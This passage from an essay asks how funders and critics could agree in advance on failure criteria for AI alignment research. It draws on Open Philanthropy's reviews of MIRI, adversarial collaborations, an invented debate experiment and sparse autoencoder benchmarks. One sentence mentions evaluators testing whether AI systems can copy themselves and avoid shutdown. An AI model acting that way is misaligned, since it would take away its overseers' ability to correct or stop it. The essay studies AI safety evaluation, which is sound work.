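If that was right, the outside reviews were a poor test of progress. Soares gave an outside reviewer, on average, about a 16% chance of rating a paper "good", and he believed that MIRI had made progress. Suppose, then, that outside reviewers are impressed 16% of the time when there has been progress and, purely for illustration, 5% of the time when there has been none. They would be unimpressed 84% of the time with progress and 95% of the time without it, so an unimpressed reviewer would raise a funder's probability that MIRI had made no progress from 50% to only 53%.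 A favourable review would be much more informative, raising the probability of progress from 50% to 76%.

The advisers' verdict on progress should have carried more weight, even by Soares's own numbers. If real progress has a 45% chance of impressing an adviser, finding one unimpressed raises the probability that there was no progress from 50% to 63%.

MIRI's prediction would also have been a convenient excuse if the agenda were worthless. Beckstead was right to ask for it beforehand, but should have asked for two forecasts for each paper, one assuming that the agenda was making progress and one assuming that it was not. If the two forecasts are the same, the funder needs another test. Soares did say he would have been very surprised if an adviser understood both the result in *Inductive Coherence* and why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, but thought the result had no bearing on the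 problem.

Some of his predictions were wrong. He gave *Proof-Producing Reflection* only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. He also expected nobody to find serious technical flaws, but an outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found several problems in its main proof and could not confirm the result. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed, and MIRI published clarifications. The outside reviewers could recognise difficult work and notice a badly written proof, but those skills are little help in judging whether an agenda will make AI safer.

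### Papers that belonged together

Soares agreed with many of the criticisms, including that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that *Asymptotic Convergence* did not add much to existing knowledge. But he had counted the two papers as a single result, and different people had reviewed them separately. He thought the interesting result was the relationship between them. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method that respects logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than one. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a method that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible.

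Trying to combine the two methods led MIRI to logical induction, a much more general way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Logical induction was the confidential fifth result, so no outside academic reviewed the work that gave the earlier papers much of their value.

Soares had also nominated a game theory paper and given it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out. The funder had sensible reasons for being selective. It preferred work by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher might contribute, and it wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over older work that Christiano might have helped with. But its selectivity made the sample less useful for judging the agenda, which was the panel's main job. A funder could avoid this problem by choosing one set of papers and letting the proposer choose another.

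One critic was surprised by the papers MIRI chose, because MIRI knew that people doubted the technical quality of its work. Soares later called this an honest miscommunication. He had meant that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI, but Open Philanthropy thought he meant that the outside reviews were weak evidence.

Yudkowsky objected to judging alignment research by its difficulty. Before the reviews, he wrote that a technique usable in a real AI would probably have a very simple core, and that most reviewers would think they could have thought of it themselves. He saw difficult proofs as a sign of where MIRI was still confused. This is plausible, but it makes the agenda harder to test, because reviewers can then no longer count unimpressive papers against it or impressive ones much in its favor. He thought progress mainly looked like greater conceptual clarity, which is hard for an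 outsider to measure.

Some of MIRI's sympathisers thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. MIRI was trying to build theories, they said, while the panel seemed to be counting papers or grading theorems. One of the panel's technical advisers replied that they had not counted papers and that several reviewers cared a lot about theory. For example, an outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* found the underlying problems very interesting but asked why its properties were the right ones to want. The reviewer also objected that the paper ignored how much computation the method would need. One sympathiser who had complained accepted that the panel had paid significant attention to theory, but was still more willing than Open Philanthropy to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

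Soares thought the main disagreement lay outside the papers. He believed that it would be very hard to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. The advisers seemed less convinced of both claims, and even perfect reviews of the papers could not have settled that disagreement.

### What might have changed Dewey's mind

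In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the part of Agent Foundations that the panel had examined. It was much more specific than the panel's verdict. He estimated that if the research reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment work, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because other approaches might make the research unnecessary, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

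Dewey's main doubt was whether a complete mathematical description of good reasoning would apply to real AI systems. One such description is AIXI, which defines an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. He had found no case where someone used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual system. He thought attempts to do so would be very informative and were the most likely thing to make him more optimistic.

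A funder could have turned this into a failure criterion by requiring someone to use a result from the agenda to predict or fix a fault in a working AI system by a certain date. Soares might well have rejected that criterion. He told Dewey that MIRI's research problems usually did not correspond to particular failures, and that he hoped the research would help the way probability theory helps people design machine learning systems. It would have been useful to have this disagreement before the deadline, because the funder could have asked what kind of help MIRI expected instead, and by when.

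Dewey also thought it counted against the agenda that few AI researchers had become strong advocates for it. He checked this test against MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed, mainly from talking to a few philosophers, was a significant advance. Few professional philosophers had taken that work up, so good work by MIRI could fail the test. He still gave the test some weight, because the advisers had engaged with the agenda in depth and other topics MIRI had proposed had attracted much more interest from AI researchers.

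Dewey wanted the work to continue at about its existing scale, even with a 10% chance of success, so that people could find out whether it was more valuable than he thought.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the decision largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one outside researcher, who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI. It remained sceptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

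The standard had become easier to meet. In 2016 the panel had compared Agent Foundations with other research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy emphasised that there was now a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A nontrivial chance is a reasonable basis for a grant if a few great successes can make up for many failures, but it is a weak failure criterion because one respected enthusiast can outweigh a panel of sceptics.

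One impressed reviewer is weaker evidence of progress the more people the funder asks, just as one success means less when a test is run repeatedly. With ten independent reviewers in the earlier illustration, at least one will be impressed about 40% of the time even without progress. Learning that someone was impressed then raises the probability of progress to only about 67%, instead of the 76% for a single reviewer. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's work, so that earlier lack of enthusiasm should count too.

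Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019. A different committee made that decision, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It awarded a further $7.7 million in 2020. Despite its warning in 2016, it gave about $14.6 million in general support over those four years.

### The failure that MIRI announced

By 2020, most of the research MIRI was excited about was no longer the kind the panel had reviewed. MIRI had shifted its main focus to a new set of directions in 2017, and in December 2020 it declared those directions a disappointment.

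MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares's description of the project as mostly secret research into practical new foundations for AI systems that people could align, without relying on methods like gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says MIRI was scaling back the directions it had described in 2018.

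Agent Foundations was a separate programme. Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI focused on it from 2013 and on the newer, more engineering-heavy directions from 2017 to 2020. MIRI continued to support both on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. The announcement was candid, but it cited no result that MIRI had agreed in advance would end the project. Because most of the work was secret, outside reviewers could not easily have decided for MIRI whether to end it.

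### Whether the panel found the same flaw

The panel could not have found the flaw that MIRI admitted in 2020, because the project it concerned did not exist when the panel met. Their concerns overlapped somewhat, since the panel thought MIRI had made limited progress on Agent Foundations, and MIRI abandoned its later focus partly because progress was too slow. Bourgon wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed. But the panel also thought other alignment research was more promising. MIRI's leaders did not conclude this from their own failure, and in 2020 they were still pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

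The panel's prediction about deep learning may have been its most useful contribution. The advisers thought Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. Bourgon reports that most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also made some of them more worried that AGI might need few further algorithmic advances. If AI develops on that schedule, people will see whether Agent Foundations is useful for aligning the resulting systems. That is a much better test than whether its papers were impressive, but the result may come too late to help a funder.

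MIRI now concentrates on warning the public about superintelligence and helping governments work out how to stop its development. Bourgon attributes this change partly to declining hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and partly to a better reception from the public and policymakers than MIRI had expected. MIRI (2025) says it still supports a small amount of in-house alignment research. Agent Foundations stopped being MIRI's main work without failing any test that MIRI and its funder had agreed on.

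## Agreeing the criterion between opponents

MIRI and Open Philanthropy told each other a good deal about what they expected, but they never agreed on a result that would count against Agent Foundations. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results have to agree on such a result before they start. They design a study together, record their predictions, and say what they will conclude if the predictions are wrong.

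The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he describes the usual exchange of critiques and replies as "angry science", in which a critic refutes the weakest argument available and then declares the whole position destroyed. He wanted opponents to run experiments together instead.

### Linda the bank teller

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried this on a dispute about a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

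Some psychologists thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated how many women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman and Tversky found that it persisted when different groups of people estimated the two numbers. Ralph Hertwig replied that some people had probably read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either group, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" covers both. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that it would remove the mistake. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the mistake would persist. Barbara Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

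In the first experiment, people estimated on average that 25 out of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers. A group that saw Hertwig's wording estimated that 40 were feminist bank tellers, a mistake Kahneman had expected. But the mistake also occurred with the wording "bank tellers who are feminists", where both men had predicted that it would not. It did not occur with a second character, James. The three researchers decided only after seeing the results that James had been a poor test.

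The two sides had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Participants in the first experiment had also estimated the size of another category, such as high school teachers. Hertwig removed that question, and with his wording the mistake disappeared. Kahneman then had people rank and estimate five extra categories, and the mistake returned. Each side got the result it wanted from the experiment it designed, much as researchers in the database of consciousness studies tended to. The collaboration at least allowed the two designs to be compared, and the difference between them suggested that people make the mistake when they are comparing Linda's job with other possibilities.

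Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end of their joint study. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated it with 1,032 participants. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The conjunction error occurred in the Linda scenario but not in the James scenario, and the results did not support Hertwig's explanation that the wording was ambiguous.

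### The procedure

Mellers and colleagues turned their experience into a set of rules. If the opponents are far apart, they choose an arbiter they both trust, who referees disagreements about the design, collects the data and keeps control of it. They agree on a first study, and each of them identifies results that would change their mind at least a little. They also say how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes all this down so that nobody can misremember it.

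The opponents accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more study. They work to deadlines, because delays cause bad feeling. At the end they publish one paper, with a joint statement of what they agree on and, if they still disagree, a separate discussion from each side. If one of them refuses to cooperate after seeing the data, the arbiter can publish with the other, so that a proposer can't suppress a bad result by withdrawing.

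Mellers and colleagues believed the method was new. An *Erratum* (2001) corrected this a few months later, after Edwin Locke wrote to tell them that he had helped Gary Latham and Miriam Erez settle a dispute in a similar way.

An earlier dispute between Kahneman and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, suggests why opponents might need the rule about the first study, even though it may look like an invitation to make excuses. They disagreed about how attention affects what people see. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. When she designed a test of his view and he lost, he did the same, an effect he called the "15 IQ point benefit".

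Kahneman's explanation is that people reason forward from a theory to what it predicts. It is hard to see in advance which small change to the theory would allow a result it seems to rule out, but much easier to work backwards to that change once the result is known. If he is right, a proposer can sincerely agree to a failure criterion and sincerely reject it a year later. The extra experiment gives the losing side one chance to show that its new explanation is correct, rather than letting it assert the explanation indefinitely.

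The opponents choose the claim and the threshold together, and the arbiter runs the test. The rules don't give anyone the other two of the five powers over a failure criterion, which are deciding that one side has lost and acting on that decision.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium, a much larger collaboration, shows what follows from that omission. It brought together supporters of two theories of consciousness and researchers committed to neither. Integrated information theory says consciousness is the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mostly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory says people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, and gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

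Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published their plan before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The theories' supporters had endorsed the predictions, and the plan sorted possible outcomes into successes, failures, and failures that would be less conclusive because the methods might have caused them. The first experiment tested three pairs of predictions.

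| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back of the brain, so adding data from the prefrontal cortex should not help | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| What happens while the person keeps looking? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image does | The prefrontal cortex has a burst of activity when the image appears and another when it goes |
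| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly |

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 participants with fMRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. Using three methods made it harder to blame a failure on the weaknesses of any one of them.

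The theories' supporters helped design the experiment but did not collect or analyse the data. For the scanner and magnetic recordings, the neutral teams used a third of the data to settle their methods, added those methods to the public plan, and then ran them on the remaining two thirds.

The opponents agreed on specific rules for the first prediction. A computer program had to work out from a person's brain activity what kind of image they were seeing and which way it was facing. A theory would fail if the program could not do both using the brain areas that the theory considered important. However, the opponents agreed beforehand that this prediction was not critical for integrated information theory, which is about the information a network has for itself, not what an outside observer can extract.

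### Which predictions failed

The program could tell faces from objects using data from either the back of the brain or the prefrontal cortex. It could also tell which way a face was pointing using data from the back of the brain, but not using prefrontal electrodes or scans. Magnetic recordings of the prefrontal cortex gave 35% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and even that small difference may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. Ferrante and colleagues called the missing information a key challenge for workspace theory, since people were plainly aware of which way the faces pointed.

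Integrated information theory had predicted that adding data from the prefrontal cortex would not help the program, and it didn't. This result confirmed the prediction but did not separate the theories, because workspace theory allows for it too. Under workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding any.

Workspace theory did worst on the second prediction. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted two bursts of activity, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. The theory's supporters could not easily blame a weak method, because the same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes had responded when the image appeared. Integrated information theory passed, with 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recording activity that lasted as long as the image, although information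 about which way a face pointed faded after half a second.

Both theories failed the third prediction on the agreed measure, which tested whether brain rhythms in different areas were synchronised. Ferrante and colleagues describe the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. They also admit that they had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Proponents of integrated information theory therefore had an excuse for this result that proponents of workspace theory did not have for the missing second burst.

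Then the team tried an exploratory measure, which checked whether the strength of the signals in different areas rose and fell together. It showed the brief connection with the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory had predicted. The connection at the back was also brief, which again counted against integrated information theory. The team had good technical reasons to try the second measure, because noise can easily disturb the first. But if the agreed measure had favoured workspace theory, they would have had less reason to look for another. Opponents who expect their main measure to be noisy should choose a backup, and decide what happens if the two disagree, before they see any data.

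### No verdict

In the 2023 plan, the researchers hoped to provide decisive evidence for or against the two theories. Two years later, Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Ferrante's co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory. Both sides could sign the paper because the neutral researchers wrote the main discussion and the supporters of each theory replied with their own interpretation in the supplement. The workspace theorists have also published their interpretation of the data elsewhere.

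Separate replies help opponents publish together and show readers where they disagree, but they also let each side keep its theory. Ferrante and colleagues had warned that the experiment tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, not the mathematical or computational idea behind the theory. A supporter can therefore give up the location, which belongs to what Lakatos called the protective belt, and keep the idea, which is the hard core. The neutral researchers themselves suggested such a retreat for workspace theory, in which the prefrontal cortex might broadcast categories but not finer details.

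Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out another limit. Some other theories of consciousness also predict that the prefrontal cortex contains the content of what people see, and others share predictions about the back of the brain. A failure therefore counts against every theory that made the prediction, and a success doesn't single out either of the two theories. Similarly, if a debate experiment failed because human judges could not follow long arguments, the result would count against every oversight method that requires people to follow them and reveal little about debate in particular.

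For a funder, the main weakness is the lack of a verdict. A scientific field can wait while people make up their minds, but a funder has to decide whether to continue a grant. Cogitate's rules were precise enough to establish that certain predictions had failed, but they didn't cover how to combine those failures. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs a formal way to do this. Two opponents judging an alignment agenda could at least specify which single failure would be enough to count the agenda as failed.

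### Whether anyone changes their mind

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned researchers who had been through an adversarial collaboration. They contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects took part. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some of this last group said their project had shown when each side's idea held.

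Nobody said that their theory alone had proved wrong, and nobody thought the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own. Five people complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough. It would be surprising if none of the 13 disputes had a clear loser. One obvious explanation is that the losers did not recognise that they had lost. Another, suggested by one arbiter, is that both sides tended to exaggerate beforehand, so each turned out to be partly right.

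Most respondents reported little or no conflict, most thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, although nine of those would be selective about the circumstances. But all of them had finished or nearly finished a collaboration. Isch and colleagues also contacted the researchers on a project that had broken down, and none of them replied. Clark and Tetlock have promoted the method, which is another reason to treat the enthusiasm with some caution.

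Opponents sometimes settle most of a dispute. Kahneman reported that happiness stops rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* reports that the two worked together, with Mellers as referee, and found that happiness does level off, but only for the least happy 20% of people. They disagreed about a narrow factual question, and both already had data on it. Critics and proposers of alignment agendas usually have much less in common.

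Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people close to a theory's main supporters rather than the supporters themselves. These people know the work but have less to lose by admitting that it failed. This seems sensible for an alignment agenda, provided the proposer agrees to be bound by the failure criteria that the recruit signs.

### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 experts in the field who were worried that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100, and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

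Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the two groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
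|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the worried group's estimates. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why estimates changed so little, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

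The cruxes were no more successful. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR, or a group like it, would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

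The Institute gives an example of a fairly informative question. Someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event happens, this person's estimate drops to about 6%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to about 30%. A sceptic who starts at 1% might have a question whose answer would raise the estimate to about 3%. These are real changes of mind, but they leave the two people far apart.

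The two groups would often be watching different events. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The groups were much closer on the broader, longer-term question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

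This study gives little hope that one experiment will settle the argument between, say, Yudkowsky and his critics. It is less discouraging about failure criteria, because the participants were predicting the fate of humanity, which depends on politics, technology and luck as well as on whether any particular method works. Two people who are 20 percentage points apart on the risk of catastrophe could still agree on what would show that judges can't follow a debate. But they would have to stick to that question, and a result that ended the agenda would barely change their larger disagreement.

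### Least feasible when most needed

In *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems* (2009), Tetlock and Mitchell proposed an adversarial collaboration on whether unconscious racial bias affects decisions at work. They also gave the best-known reason to doubt that such projects will happen: adversarial collaboration is "least feasible when most needed". Opponents who have testable theories, accept the same methods and respect each other can collaborate easily, but they would probably resolve their differences anyway. Opponents who disagree about what counts as evidence, question each other's motives and have political allies who treat any concession as weakness need help but won't accept it. Tetlock and Mitchell expected the method to be most useful in the "murky middle" between these extremes, and thought their own proposal had about an even chance of coming to nothing.

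Under their proposal, each side would state before the study how probable each result was if its own theory was right, and how probable if the other side's was. Those probabilities would determine how much a loss should lower its confidence. Suppose you are 80% sure of your theory, and the result was four times as likely under your opponent's theory as under yours. Your confidence should fall to 50%, and a second loss on the same terms should bring it down to 20%. Tetlock's earlier research suggests that experts left to make their own excuses would change their minds by less than half as much as they should. In this example, you would still be more than 65% sure after the first loss.

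They also wanted each side to commit to a threshold, the probability at which it would change its policy advice as well as its opinion. Otherwise someone who has lost the scientific argument can lower the threshold and keep recommending the same thing. In alignment, a proposer might say beforehand that debate will probably work, then say after a bad result that even a 5% chance is worth funding when the stakes are so high. That could well be true, and Dewey took a similar view of Agent Foundations. But someone who believes it should say so before the test, so that everyone knows a bad result would not end the funding.

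Seventeen years later, opponents in the dispute about unconscious bias have published an adversarial collaboration, with both Tetlock and Mitchell among the authors. Axt, Connor and colleagues, in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), tested 2,114 white Americans. People's own reports of their racial attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour. Indirect measures, which are meant to detect automatic bias, explained about a further 2.5%. The collaborators say the results allow both optimistic and pessimistic interpretations.

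So the method could handle a politically charged dispute after all. But the study used laboratory tasks, which addressed an easier question. Tetlock and Mitchell had mainly wanted to know what happens when experienced managers have to justify their decisions, and the collaborators have now agreed to study workplaces with that kind of accountability next.

Tetlock and Mitchell's objection seems to go only about that far. Opponents may be unable to test their whole disagreement but still find a part of it that they can test. *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, Heterodox Academy's guide for researchers, recommends looking for testable factual claims within moral and conceptual disagreements. The danger is that the agenda may not depend on the part opponents can agree to test.

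Opponents can agree on a failure criterion much more easily for some alignment agendas than for others. Debate's supporters and critics can both run debates and count how often judges get the answer right. Agreement would be much harder for Agent Foundations, because Dewey and Soares did not agree on what kind of practical result the research should produce. An arbiter could not have designed an experiment until they had settled that.

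Tetlock and Mitchell argue that when opponents fail to agree on terms, policymakers learn that the debate may be too politicised for science to settle. A funder, however, cannot tell from the failure alone which side is being unreasonable. One remedy is to ask each side to write down, separately, the terms on which it would accept defeat. If one side offers reasonable terms and the other offers none, the difference will be fairly easy to see.

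### An illustration with debate

In an invented example, a supporter of debate thinks there is an 80% chance that honest debaters can beat equally capable dishonest ones on questions that judges can't answer alone. A critic puts the chance at 20%, because of the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. The supporter thinks the newer prover-estimator rules have dealt with this problem, and that most useful questions have stable arguments. Their funder asks them to find out who is right.

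The critic must doubt this particular claim. Soares would be a poor choice, because he expects AI abilities to jump suddenly and could reasonably regard success with today's debaters as irrelevant. They choose an arbiter who has run experiments with human judges but has never taken a position on debate.

The supporter and the critic agree to use technical questions with two possible answers, so that a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The supporter trains the honest debater and the critic trains the dishonest one, starting from the same model and using the same computing power. Debate passes if judges are right at least 75% of the time, fails if they are right 60% of the time or less, and is inconclusive in between. They then agree on how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and the arbiter works out what each of them should believe afterwards.

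| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Supporter's new estimate | Critic's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 10% | 97% | 64% |
| Inconclusive | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Fail | 10% | 70% | 36% | 3% |

The negotiation over the middle columns may be the most useful part, because it can expose a weak test before anyone runs it. Suppose the supporter first says that debate has a 40% chance of failing the test even if the claim is true, rather than 10%, because the honest debater might be badly trained. A failure would then lower the supporter's estimate only from 80% to about 70%, and the experiment would hardly be worth running.

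The arbiter therefore asks both of them to write down the excuse they would make if they lost, and turns each excuse into a check to run before the test. The honest debater must answer nearly all the questions correctly by itself. The dishonest debater must be able to talk judges into wrong answers when nobody argues back, so that the critic can't say the honest side won only because its opponent was weak. The judges must do well in some practice debates. If any check fails, the two sides postpone the test and fix the problem. If they all pass, the supporter should be willing to accept the 10%.

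Each side may also propose one follow-up, as Hertwig and Kahneman did. If debate fails the first test and then the supporter's own follow-up, and the same probabilities apply to both, the supporter's estimate should fall from 36% to about 8%. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, so the arbiter should insist on new judges and new questions for the follow-up. Otherwise the same hidden problem could spoil both tests.

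Finally, the funder and the two opponents agree that the grant will end if the supporter's estimate, calculated from the agreed numbers, falls below 25%. It would take two failed tests to reach that point. The supporter may well argue then that neither test was fair, and may go on believing in debate for years, but the grant would still end because the agreement depends on the numbers the supporter accepted at the start, not on what the supporter believes afterwards.

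## Sparse autoencoders judged by their builders and by outsiders

The debate experiment is invented, and the real cases so far differ in both the agenda and who set the criterion, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more. Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, offer a better comparison because builders, outsiders and mixed teams have all tested them. Two of the tests used the same set of trained autoencoders.

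### More concepts than neurons

A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Many of these numbers are the outputs of single neurons, and researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. Many gave up on this because, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explains, neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

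The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, or combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes for all three, so it is hard to interpret alone, but anyone who knows the directions can tell which concept is present. If the first two concepts appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept seems only half as strong. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

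A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to recover these directions:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the network's activations and z is a much longer list, giving the strength of each candidate concept, or feature. The function σ sets weak features to zero. The second line tries to rebuild x from the features that remain, and each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the loss that training minimises:

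loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the number of features in use, multiplied by a weight, λ. If λ is 0.1, using three features with an error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.8, while using ten features with an error of 0.1 gives 1.1, so training favors using three. The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people or helpful with a task. After training, researchers usually get a language model to label each feature by showing it the passages that activate the feature most.

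### The builders' own measures

The early measures of success followed from this design. An SAE was considered good if it rebuilt the activations accurately from few features and if people could say what those features meant. Anthropic scored how well people could interpret the features on a rubric with a maximum of 14. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron in the small model Anthropic studied scored 0, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a later comparison in which SAE features responded to a narrower range of meanings than neurons.

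Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a widely used set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They thought SAEs clearly found far more structure than chance would produce. But nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so good scores could not show that an SAE had found them.

Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE that would easily score well on these ratings. A few uninterpretable features reconstruct all the activations, while many thousands of others each detect a particular pair of words, which makes the average feature very easy to explain. They recommend also reporting a score that weights each feature by how often it is active, which would reveal the problem.

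Researchers can also build artificial data in which they know the true features, much as the organisers of an auditing game know the hidden objective. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but an SAE could clearly fail this test.

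### Two comparisons with simpler methods

In early 2025, two groups asked whether SAEs were better than much simpler tools. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Stanford, tested detection (recognising a concept in a text) and steering (making a model write about it) in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's features. For each concept, they prepared 144 training passages, half of which contained it, and about 72 more for testing detection. Some of the test passages used a related word in a different sense.

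To steer with an SAE, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. Adding too much of the direction makes the answers worse, so they chose the strength using half the instructions and tested it on the rest. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

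| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |

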